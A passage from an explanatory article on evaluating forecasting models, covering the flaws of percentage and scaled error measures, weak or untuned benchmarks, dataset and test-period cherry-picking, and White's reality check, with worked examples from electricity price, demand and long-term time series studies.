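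In extreme cases, a useless forecast can have a lower MAPE than a good one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared a "statistician", who knew how the data were generated and forecast the true mean each day, with a "pessimist", who always forecast 0.05. The statistician's MAPE was about 18 times the pessimist's. Values near zero were so common that $c$ was infinite, and a lower forecast therefore always had a lower expected MAPE.

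The pessimist also had a slightly lower MAE, at 0.96 against 0.97, because the statistician forecast the mean, not the median. Forecasting the median would have lowered the statistician's MAE to 0.86. The statistician's squared error, however, was much lower than the pessimist's. Gneiting therefore recommends either telling forecasters in advance which measure will be used to score them or asking them for a specific quantity, such as the mean.

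### High prices make percentage errors smaller

An error of €4 on a price of €50 and an error of €20 on a price of €250 are both 8%. A company buying a fixed amount of electricity loses five times as much from the second error, but the MAPE is the same. If the price rises fivefold and the error triples, from €4 to €12, the MAPE falls from 8% to 4.8%. A paper whose test period had the higher prices could report a 40% lower MAPE than one with an earlier test period, even though its errors were three times as large.

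Harkin and Liu's study of the Irish market shows how much this matters. Because the price level changed so much over their test quarters, they reported relative MAE, the error ratio calculated with MAE, using a naive forecast that repeated the price from the same hour of the previous day. The table averages the quarterly results of the most accurate model and divides the average MAE by the year's average price.

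| Period | Average price, € per megawatt-hour | Best model's MAE | MAE as % of average price | Relative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 37.63 | 7.32 | 19% | 0.59 |
| 2021 | 136.07 | 17.70 | 13% | 0.68 |
| January to September 2022 | 239.83 | 36.67 | 15% | 0.79 |

Between 2020 and 2022, the error in euros grew fivefold but fell by about a fifth as a percentage of the price. Relative MAE rose by a third, so the best model lost part of its advantage over the naive forecast. Readers who saw only the percentages might conclude that forecasting improved during the energy crisis.

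If a test covers both cheap and expensive periods, MAPE gives more weight to errors in the cheap ones. A €1 error counts as 2.7% at the average price for 2020 but only 0.4% at the average for 2022. Hewamalage and colleagues describe the same problem within a single year for seasonal series, where MAPE understates errors at the peaks. Those errors may matter most to an electricity company.

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) explains why the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams, chose absolute error over percentage error. Forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, but MAPE is 50% in both cases. Percentage error is better for a user who cares equally about large and small regions or products.

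### Symmetric and weighted MAPE

Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{2\,|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{|y_t|+|\hat{y}_t|}$$

Swapping the actual value and the forecast leaves sMAPE unchanged, and no single error can exceed 200%. In the demand example, sMAPE is 44% for a forecast of 100 and 62% for forecasts of both 50 and 200. The low forecast therefore no longer has the lowest error.

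Despite its name, sMAPE is not symmetric. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 90 has an error of 10.5%, while a forecast of 110 has an error of 9.5%. It also doesn't solve the problem with zeros. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, points out that if the actual value is zero, the error is at its maximum whatever the forecast, so a miss of one unit gets the same score as a miss of a thousand. If the forecast is also zero, the error is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

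Researchers have also used different formulas for sMAPE. Some leave out the absolute values in the denominator, so the measure can be negative. Hyndman writes that he couldn't reproduce the published sMAPE results of the M3 forecasting competition with any of the definitions. Readers should therefore check the formulas before comparing sMAPE figures from two papers.

Weighted MAPE, also called WAPE, adds up the errors before dividing:

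$$\text{WAPE} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t|}$$

WAPE equals the MAE divided by the average size of the actual values. One near-zero value distorts it little, and on a single series it always ranks models in the same order as MAE. In the ten-hour example, a near-zero price in the last hour gives a WAPE of 8.9% and a MAPE of 87.2%.

But WAPE still falls when prices rise, as the percentage column in the Irish table shows. It also relies on one average to represent the whole test period. Hewamalage and colleagues show that when a series drops partway through a test, the lower total makes the same error look larger. For products that rarely sell, WAPE, like MAE, favors forecasting zero every time.

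### MASE and relative MAE

Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the model's MAE by the average error of the naive forecast on the fitting data:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE on the test data}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}$$

Here $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the fitting data. For seasonal series, researchers often replace $y_{t-1}$ with the value from the same point in the previous cycle. Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE in 2006 as the best available measure because it can handle zeros and negative values. It is undefined only if all the fitting data are equal. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) adds that MASE works with the Diebold–Mariano test. On a single series, dividing every loss difference by the same number leaves the test statistic unchanged.

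MASE's weakness is that its denominator and its errors come from different periods. An invented example shows how a shock before or after the split affects MASE.

| | Naive MAE, fitting data | Naive MAE, test data | Model's MAE, test data | MASE | Relative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm fitting data, shock in the test | 3 | 15 | 12 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Shock in the fitting data, calm test | 15 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.24 | 1.20 |

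In the first row, the model is 20% better than the naive forecast on the test dates, but its MASE of 4 makes it look very poor. In the second row, it is 20% worse than the naive forecast, but its MASE of 0.24 looks excellent. A model fitted on the energy crisis and tested on the calmer years afterward could have a very low MASE for this reason alone. Hewamalage and colleagues give a similar example, where a sudden change at the forecast origin gives a model a MASE above 1 even though it beat the seasonal naive forecast on the test dates.

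The usual denominator of MASE is based on one-step errors, so a model that forecasts twelve months ahead may have a MASE well above 1 and still be more accurate than a naive forecast for the same horizon. MASE values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same horizon and similar fitting data.

Relative MAE avoids the mismatch because both errors come from the test dates, but it changes whenever the naive forecast does better or worse. In Harkin and Liu's results, the best model's MAE rose only from 35.1 to 37.7 between the first and second quarters of 2022, while its relative MAE rose from 0.62 to 0.95. These figures imply that the MAE of the naive forecast, which uses yesterday's price to predict today's, fell from about 57 to about 40. Most of the rise in relative MAE therefore came from the naive forecast improving.

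Averaging ratios over many series creates another problem. Suppose a model's MAE is half the naive forecast's on one series and twice the naive forecast's on another. The ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which suggests that the model is worse, although its gain on one series matches its loss on the other in proportion. MASE has the same fault. Davydenko and Fildes recommend a geometric average instead:

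$$\text{average relative MAE} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i n_i \ln r_i}{\sum_i n_i}\right)$$

$r_i$ is the relative MAE on series $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of forecasts for it. In the example, the result is exactly 1. A geometric average can also mislead, because a model with no errors on one series would score zero overall, however badly it did on the rest.

On the consumer goods data, the experts' adjustments appeared to help under some error measures but not others. The last column uses the software's forecast as the benchmark, so values below 1 mean that the adjustments improved the forecast.

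| Experts' adjustments | MAPE of software's forecast | MAPE after adjustment | Average relative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 38.9% | 61.5% | 0.96 |
| Downward | 70.5% | 45.1% | 0.71 |
| All | 47.9% | 56.9% | 0.90 |

Expert adjustments made the forecasts worse overall as measured by MAPE, but reduced the error by a statistically significant 10% as measured by average relative MAE. Downward adjustments helped on both measures. The results differed for upward adjustments, where a few large overestimates of low sales can dominate MAPE. But the evidence on upward adjustments is mixed, because MAE divided by each product's average sales also rose, from 0.37 to 0.42.

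### When MAPE is a reasonable choice

MAPE works well for series that stay far from zero and are fairly predictable, such as a country's total electricity demand. For a lognormal outcome, the forecast that minimizes MAPE is the median multiplied by $e^{-\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. With $\sigma$ at 0.05, which corresponds to typical errors of around 4%, the forecast is only 0.25% below the median. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, it is 22% below. In the first case the bias hardly matters, and MAPE is easier to explain than a scaled error. Hyndman prefers MAPE to sMAPE "when it makes sense", and otherwise recommends MASE.

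Large comparisons also give some support to the view that the choice of measure matters little. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021), a large empirical study, found only small discrepancies between measures in how they ranked methods, especially between measures of the same type. Hewamalage and colleagues report that it also found little difference in accuracy when models were fitted to one measure and scored on another. The 24% gain in the lognormal example need not contradict this, because the gain depends on how uncertain and lopsided the outcomes are and would be negligible for smooth series.

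Armstrong and Collopy found that error measures agreed more closely when they were applied to more series. They ranked eleven methods with six measures and calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.34 with 18 yearly series and 0.68 with 90. To check each measure's consistency, they also compared its rankings across separate samples of series. The average correlation across samples was 0.50 for MAPE and 0.20 for RMSE, so MAPE was the more reliable of the two on small samples.

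These results apply less well to a paper that tests on one electricity market or a handful of datasets. With so few series, one month of low prices or one price spike can decide the ranking. Even when measures of single-value forecasts agree on a ranking, it can change when researchers score prediction intervals instead.

The size of the gain can also depend on the error measure, even when the ranking does not. For the garden shop in the first section, the model's error is 3% higher than the seasonal naive forecast's on MAPE, 10% higher on MAE and 26% higher on RMSE.

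## Weak benchmark forecasts

No error measure can repair a comparison with a weak rival, such as the garden shop's with the plain naive forecast. Splitting the error ratio in two isolates the rival's effect:

$$\frac{\text{model's error}}{\text{rival's error}} = \frac{\text{model's error}}{\text{best simple method's error}} \times \frac{\text{best simple method's error}}{\text{rival's error}}$$

The ratio of a model's error to a rival's equals the model's error divided by the best simple method's, multiplied by the simple method's error divided by the rival's. The first factor is below 1 only if the model beats the simple method, while the second shows how far the rival falls short of it. If the model's error is 9, the rival's 12 and the best simple method's 8, a paper can report a 25% gain over the rival even though the model's error is 12.5% higher than the simple method's.

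### Three ways to make a comparison too easy

The benchmark may use a method that doesn't suit the data. Suppose hourly electricity demand swings smoothly between 30 and 50 gigawatts every day. A naive forecast made twelve hours ahead uses demand at 3 a.m. to predict demand at 3 p.m., for example, and its MAE is about 12.7 gigawatts. A seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the previous day's value for the same hour, might have an MAE of 1.5 gigawatts. A model with an MAE of 3 gigawatts then has an error ratio of 0.24 against the naive forecast but 2 against the seasonal naive forecast.

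The competing model may also be untuned. Most methods have settings that researchers choose by trial, and researchers usually try more settings for their own model than for its competitors. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) traced the errors that successive papers reported for DLinear, a simple linear model from 2022. The task was to forecast 96 steps, or 16 hours, of the Weather dataset, which contains German weather measurements taken every ten minutes. The errors are mean squared errors on rescaled data, as in most of this literature. Each paper except the last introduced the model listed in the first column.

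| Model introduced | Year | DLinear's error, common settings | DLinear's error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 2022 | | 0.176 |
| PatchTST | 2023 | | 0.176 |
| TimesNet | 2023 | 0.196 | |
| iTransformer | 2024 | 0.196 | |
| TimeMixer | 2024 | 0.195 | 0.176 |
| TimeXer | 2024 | 0.196 | |
| None (Brigato and colleagues' test) | 2025 | 0.198 | 0.168 |

The higher figures come from an attempt to compare the models fairly. The TimesNet paper gave every model the same input, the previous 96 values, although the DLinear paper had already reported that DLinear does poorly with fewer than 336. In the Weather data, 96 values cover less than a day, so the input doesn't include the value from the same time the day before. A new model with an error of 0.180 would appear 8% better than DLinear at the higher figure of 0.196, but 7% worse at the lower figure of 0.168.

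Input length can also reverse a ranking of neural networks. Abdelmalak (2025), in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, reports that Crossformer clearly beats TimeMixer when both receive 96 past values but loses to it when both receive 336. He therefore recommends tuning the input length separately for each model.

Finally, authors may copy a rival model's figures from an earlier paper with a different setup. Moretti and colleagues find this common in work on neural forecasting, and warn that it hides differences in how researchers prepared the data. The three entries of 0.196 in the table may be copies or fresh runs with the same settings. Either way, researchers kept reporting a weak result for DLinear after a much better one had been published.

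### A chain of gains without progress

Weak rivals can make a whole field appear to improve when it doesn't. In this invented example, four papers test on the same data.

| Paper | Rival's error | New model's error | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.0 | 11.7 | 10% |
| B | 12.5 | 11.0 | 12% |
| C | 12.0 | 10.8 | 10% |
| D | 14.0 | 11.2 | 20% |

If a well-tuned older method has an error of 10.5 on these data, none of the four papers improved on it, even though their reported gains compound to a 43% reduction in error.

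This argument comes from research on search engines. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) examined a decade of papers that tested search methods on shared document collections from TREC, an evaluation program in which many teams run their systems on the same queries. (Timothy Armstrong is not the Armstrong who studied error measures with Collopy.) Dozens of experiments showed improvements, many of them statistically significant, but there was little sign that search had become better overall. The benchmarks that new methods were compared with often scored below the median of the systems that had originally taken part in TREC.

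In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper on the same survey, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues counted 108 relevant papers from two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Only three reported a higher score on the standard search task than the best original TREC system. Terrier, a search system that anyone could download from 2005, beat all but four of the later published results on one collection. The 108 papers used 83 different test collections, many of them subsets or combinations of the originals, so reviewers could rarely compare scores across papers.

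The best of many TREC systems probably scored well partly by luck, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a harsh benchmark. They still found it surprising that later researchers so rarely beat it, since those researchers could see the answers and the TREC teams could not. The stagnation wasn't universal, as scores kept rising on one task, finding the key web pages on a topic.

A technique that improves a weak method may do nothing for a strong one, which may already correct the same fault. For example, adding the day of the week to a model's input helps if the input covers only two days, but may help little if it covers two weeks. A significant Diebold–Mariano statistic shows only that the new model was more accurate than the rival in the paper, however poor that rival was.

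The same criticism returned when researchers applied neural networks to search. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019) recounts how the computer scientist Jimmy Lin identified two papers whose neural models beat weak benchmarks but did no better than a well-tuned older method based on matching words. Lin withdrew his criticism in 2019, after BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text, produced gains that he considered substantial. So a history of weak comparisons is a reason to doubt the next reported gain, but that gain may still be real.

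### Linear models against Transformers

Forecasting had its own version of this dispute. Transformers are neural networks that learn which parts of an input sequence to weigh most heavily, and they underlie most language models. From about 2019, researchers adapted them to forecast hundreds of steps ahead, and each new version had lower errors than the last. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared them with linear models of a single layer. In its simplest form, such a model is

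$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_{h,l}\, y_{t+1-l}$$

Here $L$ is the number of past values and $w_{h,l}$ is the weight on the value $l$ places back in the forecast for step $h$. With 336 past values and 96 steps to forecast, the model has 32,256 weights. DLinear, one of the versions tested, first splits the series into a trend and a remainder. On nine standard datasets, the linear models beat the existing Transformers in every case, often by a wide margin.

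In a 2022 preprint, Zeng and colleagues attributed the Transformers' earlier success mainly to a difference in forecasting strategy. Many older methods forecast one step at a time and use each forecast as input for the next, so early errors carry into every later step. The Transformers forecast all the steps at once. When a linear model did the same, the Transformers' advantage disappeared. The earlier papers had compared models that differed in both architecture and forecasting strategy, and had attributed the difference in accuracy to architecture.

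Newer networks, including PatchTST and iTransformer, then beat DLinear, and their authors again reported winning most comparisons. Brigato and colleagues tested five such models on 14 datasets, tuning each with equal effort. An automatic search tried up to 40 combinations of settings per model, including input lengths from 96 to 512, and picked the best on data outside the test period. They trained more than 3,500 networks. On three common datasets, the tuned models' errors were similar to or lower than the best the original authors had published, so the tuning had not put the models at a disadvantage.

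| Model | Share of comparisons won in its own paper | Average rank among the five, tuned equally |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 50% | 3.21 |
| PatchTST | 88% | 2.93 |
| iTransformer | 33% (71% after averaging similar datasets) | 2.93 |
| TimeMixer | 94% with common settings, 81% after tuning | 3.00 |
| TimeXer | 86% | 2.93 |

Both columns use squared error. Five equally good models would each have an average rank of 3, and all five came close to that. Brigato and colleagues then added their own model and ran a Friedman test on all six. The test checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would explain, and it gave a p-value of 0.95.

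That result doesn't prove the models equal, because fourteen datasets give the test little power and ranks ignore the size of a win. On a dataset of brain signals, iTransformer's error was less than half of any rival's. On one dataset from an electrical transformer, DLinear's error was about 30% above the lowest. The only two models that differed significantly were iTransformer and the paper's own modification of it, which won on 11 of 14 datasets with a p-value of about 0.05. Among fifteen pairs, chance alone would produce roughly one such result.

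*There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, covers eight models and about 5,000 networks and reaches the same conclusion. The results under equal tuning weaken both the claims made for the newer networks and the idea that a linear model is enough. DLinear had the worst average rank of the five, though not by much.

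### Differences that have nothing to do with the architecture

Models can differ in more than tuning. Moretti and colleagues looked at two choices that papers often leave out or mention only in passing. One is whether a model uses the same parameters for every series in a dataset or gives each series some of its own. The other is whether it receives calendar information, such as the hour and the day of the week. They changed only these choices in iTransformer, and the table gives its mean squared error 96 steps ahead.

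| Dataset | Shared parameters, no calendar | Shared parameters, calendar | Some separate parameters, calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use of 321 customers | 0.167 | 0.154 | 0.139 |
| Weather, 21 variables | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.154 |
| Road traffic, 862 sensors | 0.444 | 0.409 | 0.435 |
| Solar output, 137 plants | 0.221 | 0.197 | 0.189 |

Together the two choices lowered the error on electricity use by 17% and on weather by 12%. Using separate parameters for each series reduced the error on weather, where the series are different physical quantities, but increased it on traffic, where all the sensors record the same quantity. Some authors had used separate parameters without discussing them. Moretti and colleagues had to read TimeMixer's code to find that it used them, and removing them raised its error on electricity use from 0.151 to 0.180.

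They then compared seven neural networks, from a plain one with a few layers to PatchTST, with three linear models. They matched inputs and tuning across the architectures, using a longer input of 336 steps for most datasets and calendar information for all.

| Dataset | Best linear model | Seven neural networks, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.144 | 0.147–0.149 |
| Electricity use | 0.134 | 0.125–0.147 |
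| Road traffic | 0.407 | 0.345–0.390 |
| Solar output | 0.222 | 0.189–0.203 |

On weather, the networks' errors differ by about 1%, and a linear regression fitted separately to each variable beats them all. The choice of architecture matters far less there than the parameters and inputs in the previous table. On road traffic and solar output, the best network's error is 15% below the best linear model's, and on traffic PatchTST leads the next network by about 5%. Neural networks therefore do have an advantage on those two datasets, but most of it is shared across designs.

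Moretti and colleagues also removed the part of iTransformer that relates one series to another, which its developers had presented as its main innovation. The error stayed about the same on three datasets and fell by 7% on solar output. The tests cover only four datasets and one horizon, so the component may still help in other cases, but they show that a lower error for the whole model is poor evidence that any particular part of it helps.

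More recently, *ReNF* similarly describes a plain neural network that beats complex recent models on nearly all the usual benchmarks, after changes that include averaging its parameters to make training more stable. The developers tested their own model against other people's, so their reported gain needs as much scrutiny as the others.

### A strong regression for electricity prices

Electricity price forecasters have tried to solve the problem by agreeing on strong benchmarks in advance. In 2021 Jesús Lago and colleagues criticized studies in their field for using private data and short test periods, and for rarely comparing new models with simpler ones known to work well. They published data for the five markets mentioned earlier, each with a test period of about two years, and code for two benchmark models.

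One benchmark is a linear regression with more than 200 candidate inputs, such as recent prices and forecasts of demand. It uses the lasso, a fitting method that penalizes large coefficients and sets the least useful ones to zero. The other is a neural network with two hidden layers. Both are refitted daily, and later authors can run either one on their own test dates instead of copying its published errors. The network was generally more accurate, but usually by only a few percent, and the regression took far less time to compute.

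In El Mahtout and Ziel's three-year test on German prices, a neural network's MAE was 6% lower than a linear model's, but less than 1% lower when the energy crisis was excluded. A paper that compared a network only with a small regression on a few past prices could report a much bigger gain. El Mahtout and Ziel's own model was much more accurate than both, which weak benchmarks can't easily explain.

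### Gains that survive stronger rivals

Some researchers have strengthened the forecasts they compare their models with to see whether their conclusions hold. *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can forecast a series from known future changes in whatever drives it, such as the settings of a water network. Its 37,665 tasks come from simulations of data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks. In half of the design, future conditions repeat past ones, and in the other half they go beyond them. The paper reports skill scores, measured mainly against the naive forecast.

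Ashok and colleagues used regressions as their simple benchmarks, including XGBoost, a form of boosted decision trees. In the main results, these regressions used only the driving variables as inputs, not the recent values of the series. They then tried 34 variants with more inputs, and the best did much better.

| Model | Skill, untuned | Skill, tuned | Skill in new conditions, untuned | Skill in new conditions, tuned |
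|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 42.9% | 51.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 32.9% | −6.7% | 0.2% |
| Ridge regression (shrinks coefficients) | 25.4% | 32.7% | −6.1% | 0.7% |

Tuning raised the scores by 7 to 9 points, cutting XGBoost's error by 15%, but the leading models stayed ahead. Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose language model that received the numbers as text, scored 72.5%. Among the time series foundation models, t0-gamma scored 64.5% and TimesFM-3 61.6%. Ashok and colleagues picked the regression variants by their scores on the test itself, which favors the regressions and makes the remaining lead more convincing. However, they did not tune XGBoost's main settings, such as tree depth.

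A smaller conclusion did change. Untuned XGBoost scored below all seven foundation models, but tuned XGBoost scored above three of them, including Chronos-2 at 50.8%. Part of the original gap came from the measure, which favors models that forecast a range of outcomes, while the regressions gave a single number. On WAPE, which scores only the central forecast, even untuned XGBoost was slightly ahead of the same three. Tuned XGBoost still scored below every foundation model in new conditions.

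The choice of benchmark forecast also changed the size of the gains but not the order of the models. When the benchmark was untuned linear regression instead of the last value, TimesFM-3's skill fell from 61.6% to 46.9% and Claude's from 72.5% to 63.1%. The tasks are partly artificial, with noise-free relationships that the researchers imposed, so these margins may not carry over to real data.

In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Tan Jerome and Simon (2026) used real data to test how much history a simple method needs to catch up with a foundation model. They compared six foundation models from the Chronos, Moirai and Lag-Llama families with four simple methods: the seasonal naive forecast, ARIMA, XGBoost and exponential smoothing, which averages past values with more weight on recent ones. They fitted the simple methods to between 2% and 100% of the available fitting data on 30 datasets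 and used the foundation models without any fitting.

On 16 datasets, the best foundation model beat every simple method however much data the simple methods had. On six others, a simple method needed at most 5% of the data to catch up, and on the remaining eight it needed at least 20%. The table gives the MASE of the best model of each type when the simple methods had all the data.

| Dataset | Best foundation model | Best simple method | Error ratio |
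|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian counts, hourly | 0.381 | 1.291 (XGBoost) | 0.30 |
| Australian electricity demand, half-hourly | 0.337 | 0.740 (XGBoost) | 0.46 |
| Customers' electricity use, hourly | 0.369 | 0.454 (seasonal naive) | 0.81 |
| US births, daily | 1.645 | 1.652 (ARIMA) | 1.00 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 1.742 | 1.615 (seasonal naive) | 1.08 |
| Solar output, every 10 minutes | 1.339 | 1.133 (seasonal naive) | 1.18 |
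| M3 competition, monthly | 2.061 | 0.602 (ARIMA) | 3.42 |

With all the data available, foundation models led on 18 of the 30 datasets, and by more than 5% on 13 of them. No simple method was best on more than 11 datasets, so a paper that used only one as a benchmark would usually have a weaker comparison than it could. The choice of benchmark has a large effect on the average improvement. The best foundation model's average MASE of 0.88 was 38% below the seasonal naive forecast's and 64% below XGBoost's, although a few datasets with very high errors strongly influence these averages.

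The simple methods were also weaker than they had to be. Tan Jerome and Simon didn't tune them, and they fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing to at most the latest 200 values, or about eight days of hourly data. They also limited the seasonal cycle in both methods to 24 steps. The Australian demand series is half-hourly and has 48 steps a day, so neither method could represent its daily pattern. XGBoost couldn't follow trends beyond the range of its fitting data. Tan Jerome and Simon acknowledge that better versions of these methods might catch up sooner on some datasets. The foundation models could use the whole recent history, and their developers may have trained them on some of these public datasets.

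Tuning lowered errors by about 15% in the DLinear and XGBoost examples, so better tuning of the benchmarks might erase a 19% lead on customers' electricity use, but probably not a 70% lead on pedestrian counts.

### Where weak rivals explain the gain

For neural networks built since 2022 to forecast the standard long-term datasets, the evidence favors the second explanation, that evaluation choices account for most of the reported gain. The leads almost disappear when the models are tuned equally, and choices unrelated to the architecture change the errors more than the architecture does. Road traffic and solar output are partial exceptions, because neural networks still beat linear models there when both had the same inputs.

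The evidence for foundation models is stronger. They lead clearly on many hourly and half-hourly series with strong daily patterns, and on short seasonal series where simple methods have too little data to fit. Among ten seasonal datasets with fewer than 700 values for fitting, no simple method could match them with less than 20% of the data. But on six of the ten, the series were too short at that point to fit any simple method, so there was nothing to compare the foundation models with. On five of them, a simple method became more accurate than the foundation models once it had more data.

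Simple methods had the advantage from the start on series that change little from one step to the next, such as exchange rates, wind power and a set of American economic indicators. This fits the third explanation, that accuracy depends on conditions, but the conditions are hard to recognize in advance. Tan Jerome and Simon tried to predict which of the three outcomes a dataset would have from its length, seasonality, noise and persistence. Their classifier was right for 40% of datasets, less than the 53% they would have gotten by always guessing that foundation models would win. For a new series, they recommend a small trial that includes all four simple methods.

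## Choosing datasets, dates and summaries after seeing the results

Authors can compare their model with a strong, well-tuned benchmark and still report a gain that isn't real. They may have tried several datasets, test periods or ways of averaging the errors, and each try gives the model another chance to beat the benchmark by luck. If they choose what to report after seeing the results, readers will tend to see the lucky comparisons.

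### How often luck produces a gain

Suppose a new model is exactly as accurate as its rival, and any one test has a 5% chance of showing a significant gain anyway. An author who runs $k$ independent tests will see at least one false gain with probability

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

Suppose two models are equally accurate and are compared with several independent tests at the 5% level. The chance that at least one test finds a significant difference is 40% for ten tests and 64% for twenty. Five datasets, two error measures and two test periods already give twenty combinations. These combinations share data, so the true chance is lower than 64%, but it is still well above 5%.

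Selection also exaggerates the size of a gain. Suppose a team trains ten variants of a model, each with a long-run MAE of exactly 10, and the test dates add random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each measured MAE. The best of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean, so the best variant will have a measured MAE of about 9.54 on average.

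| Equally good variants tried | Best one's average lead, in standard deviations | Apparent gain in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6% |
| 40 | 2.16 | 6.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5% |

Variants of one model usually make similar errors on the same dates, which shrinks the lead that the best variant gains by chance. If every pair of variants has a correlation of 0.75, that lead is half as large as it would be if the variants were uncorrelated.

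Trying many variants does not bias the final test score if researchers choose among them using validation data kept separate from both the fitting data and the test period. Selection then makes only the winner's validation score look too good. *TS-RSI* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) had a language model write forecasting programs and revise them repeatedly, keeping the programs that scored best on validation data. Up to ten rounds of this improved the median test error by at most 0.8%, and the validation scores overstated the gains. The test score loses this protection once researchers change the model in response to it.

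### Thirteen models on chosen datasets

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how far the choice of datasets alone can change a ranking. They tested seven classical methods, such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing, and six neural networks on thirteen benchmark datasets by their count, although their list has fourteen entries. The datasets range from collections of tens of thousands of short series from forecasting competitions to single long series from electricity transformers. They ranked the models by symmetric MAPE on subsets of the datasets and recorded each model's best rank.

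| Datasets in the test | Possible choices from thirteen | Models that could come first | Models that could reach the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 286 | 54% (7 of 13) | 92% (12 of 13) |
| 4 | 715 | 46% (6 of 13) | 77% (10 of 13) |
| 6 | 1,716 | | 77% (10 of 13) |

Roque and colleagues found that papers typically use three to six datasets. They don't report what share of models are possible winners with six datasets, but they do report that moving from three to six lowers the risk of wrongly naming a model the best by about 40%. Applying that reduction to the seven possible winners would leave about four.

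Erratic models gain most from dataset selection. Informer and TCN, a network that uses convolutions, each ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. Careful selection could still put Informer first on five datasets and TCN first on six. NHITS, a newer neural network, and exponential smoothing had the best median ranks. Exponential smoothing was steadier than NHITS, though it once ranked twelfth.

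These percentages describe what an author could do by searching every combination of datasets, not how many published winners owe their place to such a search. If an author picked four datasets at random, each model would have, on average, a one in thirteen chance of coming first. Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" for both deliberate and random choices, so the word in their title is not an accusation. Their results also give some evidence that the models differ in accuracy, because seven of the thirteen could not come first on any choice of four datasets. If all the models had been equally good, nearly all of them should have come first on at least one of the 715 choices.

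The study probably understates how much freedom researchers have, because it keeps all thirteen models in every comparison, whereas researchers who propose a new model also choose which competing models to include.

### Searching for a start date

Researchers can also choose a test period after seeing the results, by trying many dates at which to split the data. They can try many models on the same held-out dates, too, and report the best. For this reason, Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian argued in the mid-2000s that testing on held-out dates does not protect against finding patterns by trying many models, although many researchers treat it as a safeguard.

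Suppose two equally accurate models have each made 120 monthly forecasts, and the author can start the test period in any month but must end it where the data end. The table gives the chance that a Diebold–Mariano test at the 5% level finds a significant difference for at least one starting month.

| Starting dates tried | Test periods | Chance of a significant difference | Same number of independent tests |
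|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 months | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | last 60 and 120 months | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | last 24, 48, 72, 96 and 120 months | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | every multiple of 12 months | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | every multiple of 6 months | 25% | 64% |

The third column comes from a standard calculation for medical trials in which researchers test the results repeatedly as patients join. It assumes that the loss differences are independent from month to month. The chance of a false finding rises more slowly than it would for independent tests because the periods overlap, but ten tries still nearly quadruple it. Half of the false findings would favor the rival, and a selective author would not report those.

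Peter Hansen and Allan Timmermann analyzed this problem in a 2012 working paper, *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*. They showed that when researchers search over split dates, the dates on which the test period begins, conventional tests can reject the hypothesis that two models are equally accurate far too often. False findings are most likely when the test period is short. Long test periods are also best at detecting real differences. To correct for the search, they proposed comparing the smallest p-value across all the split dates with a stricter threshold. In applications to stock returns and inflation, they found that the conclusions could depend heavily on the split.

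Short test periods therefore make selective reporting easier, because their results are noisier and, as with the one-day solar tests, there are more of them to choose from.

### White's reality check

The economist Halbert White published a general correction for many tries in 2000, which he called the reality check. It tests whether the best of several models beats the benchmark forecast by more than the best of several useless models would. The procedure has five steps:

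1. For each of the $m$ models tried, subtract the model's loss from the benchmark's on every test date, and average the $n$ differences to get $\bar{d}_k$.
2. Take the largest scaled average, $V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar{d}_k$.
3. Build an artificial test period by drawing blocks of consecutive dates at random, with repeats, and using the same dates for every model.
4. Recalculate each model's average on the artificial period, subtract the original $\bar{d}_k$ so that no model has a true advantage, and take the largest scaled result.
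5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial maximums that are at least as large as $V$.

Using the same dates for every model preserves the correlation between them, so twenty nearly identical variants count as little more than one try. With ten independent and equally noisy models, the best one needs a gain of about 2.57 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.64 for a single model.

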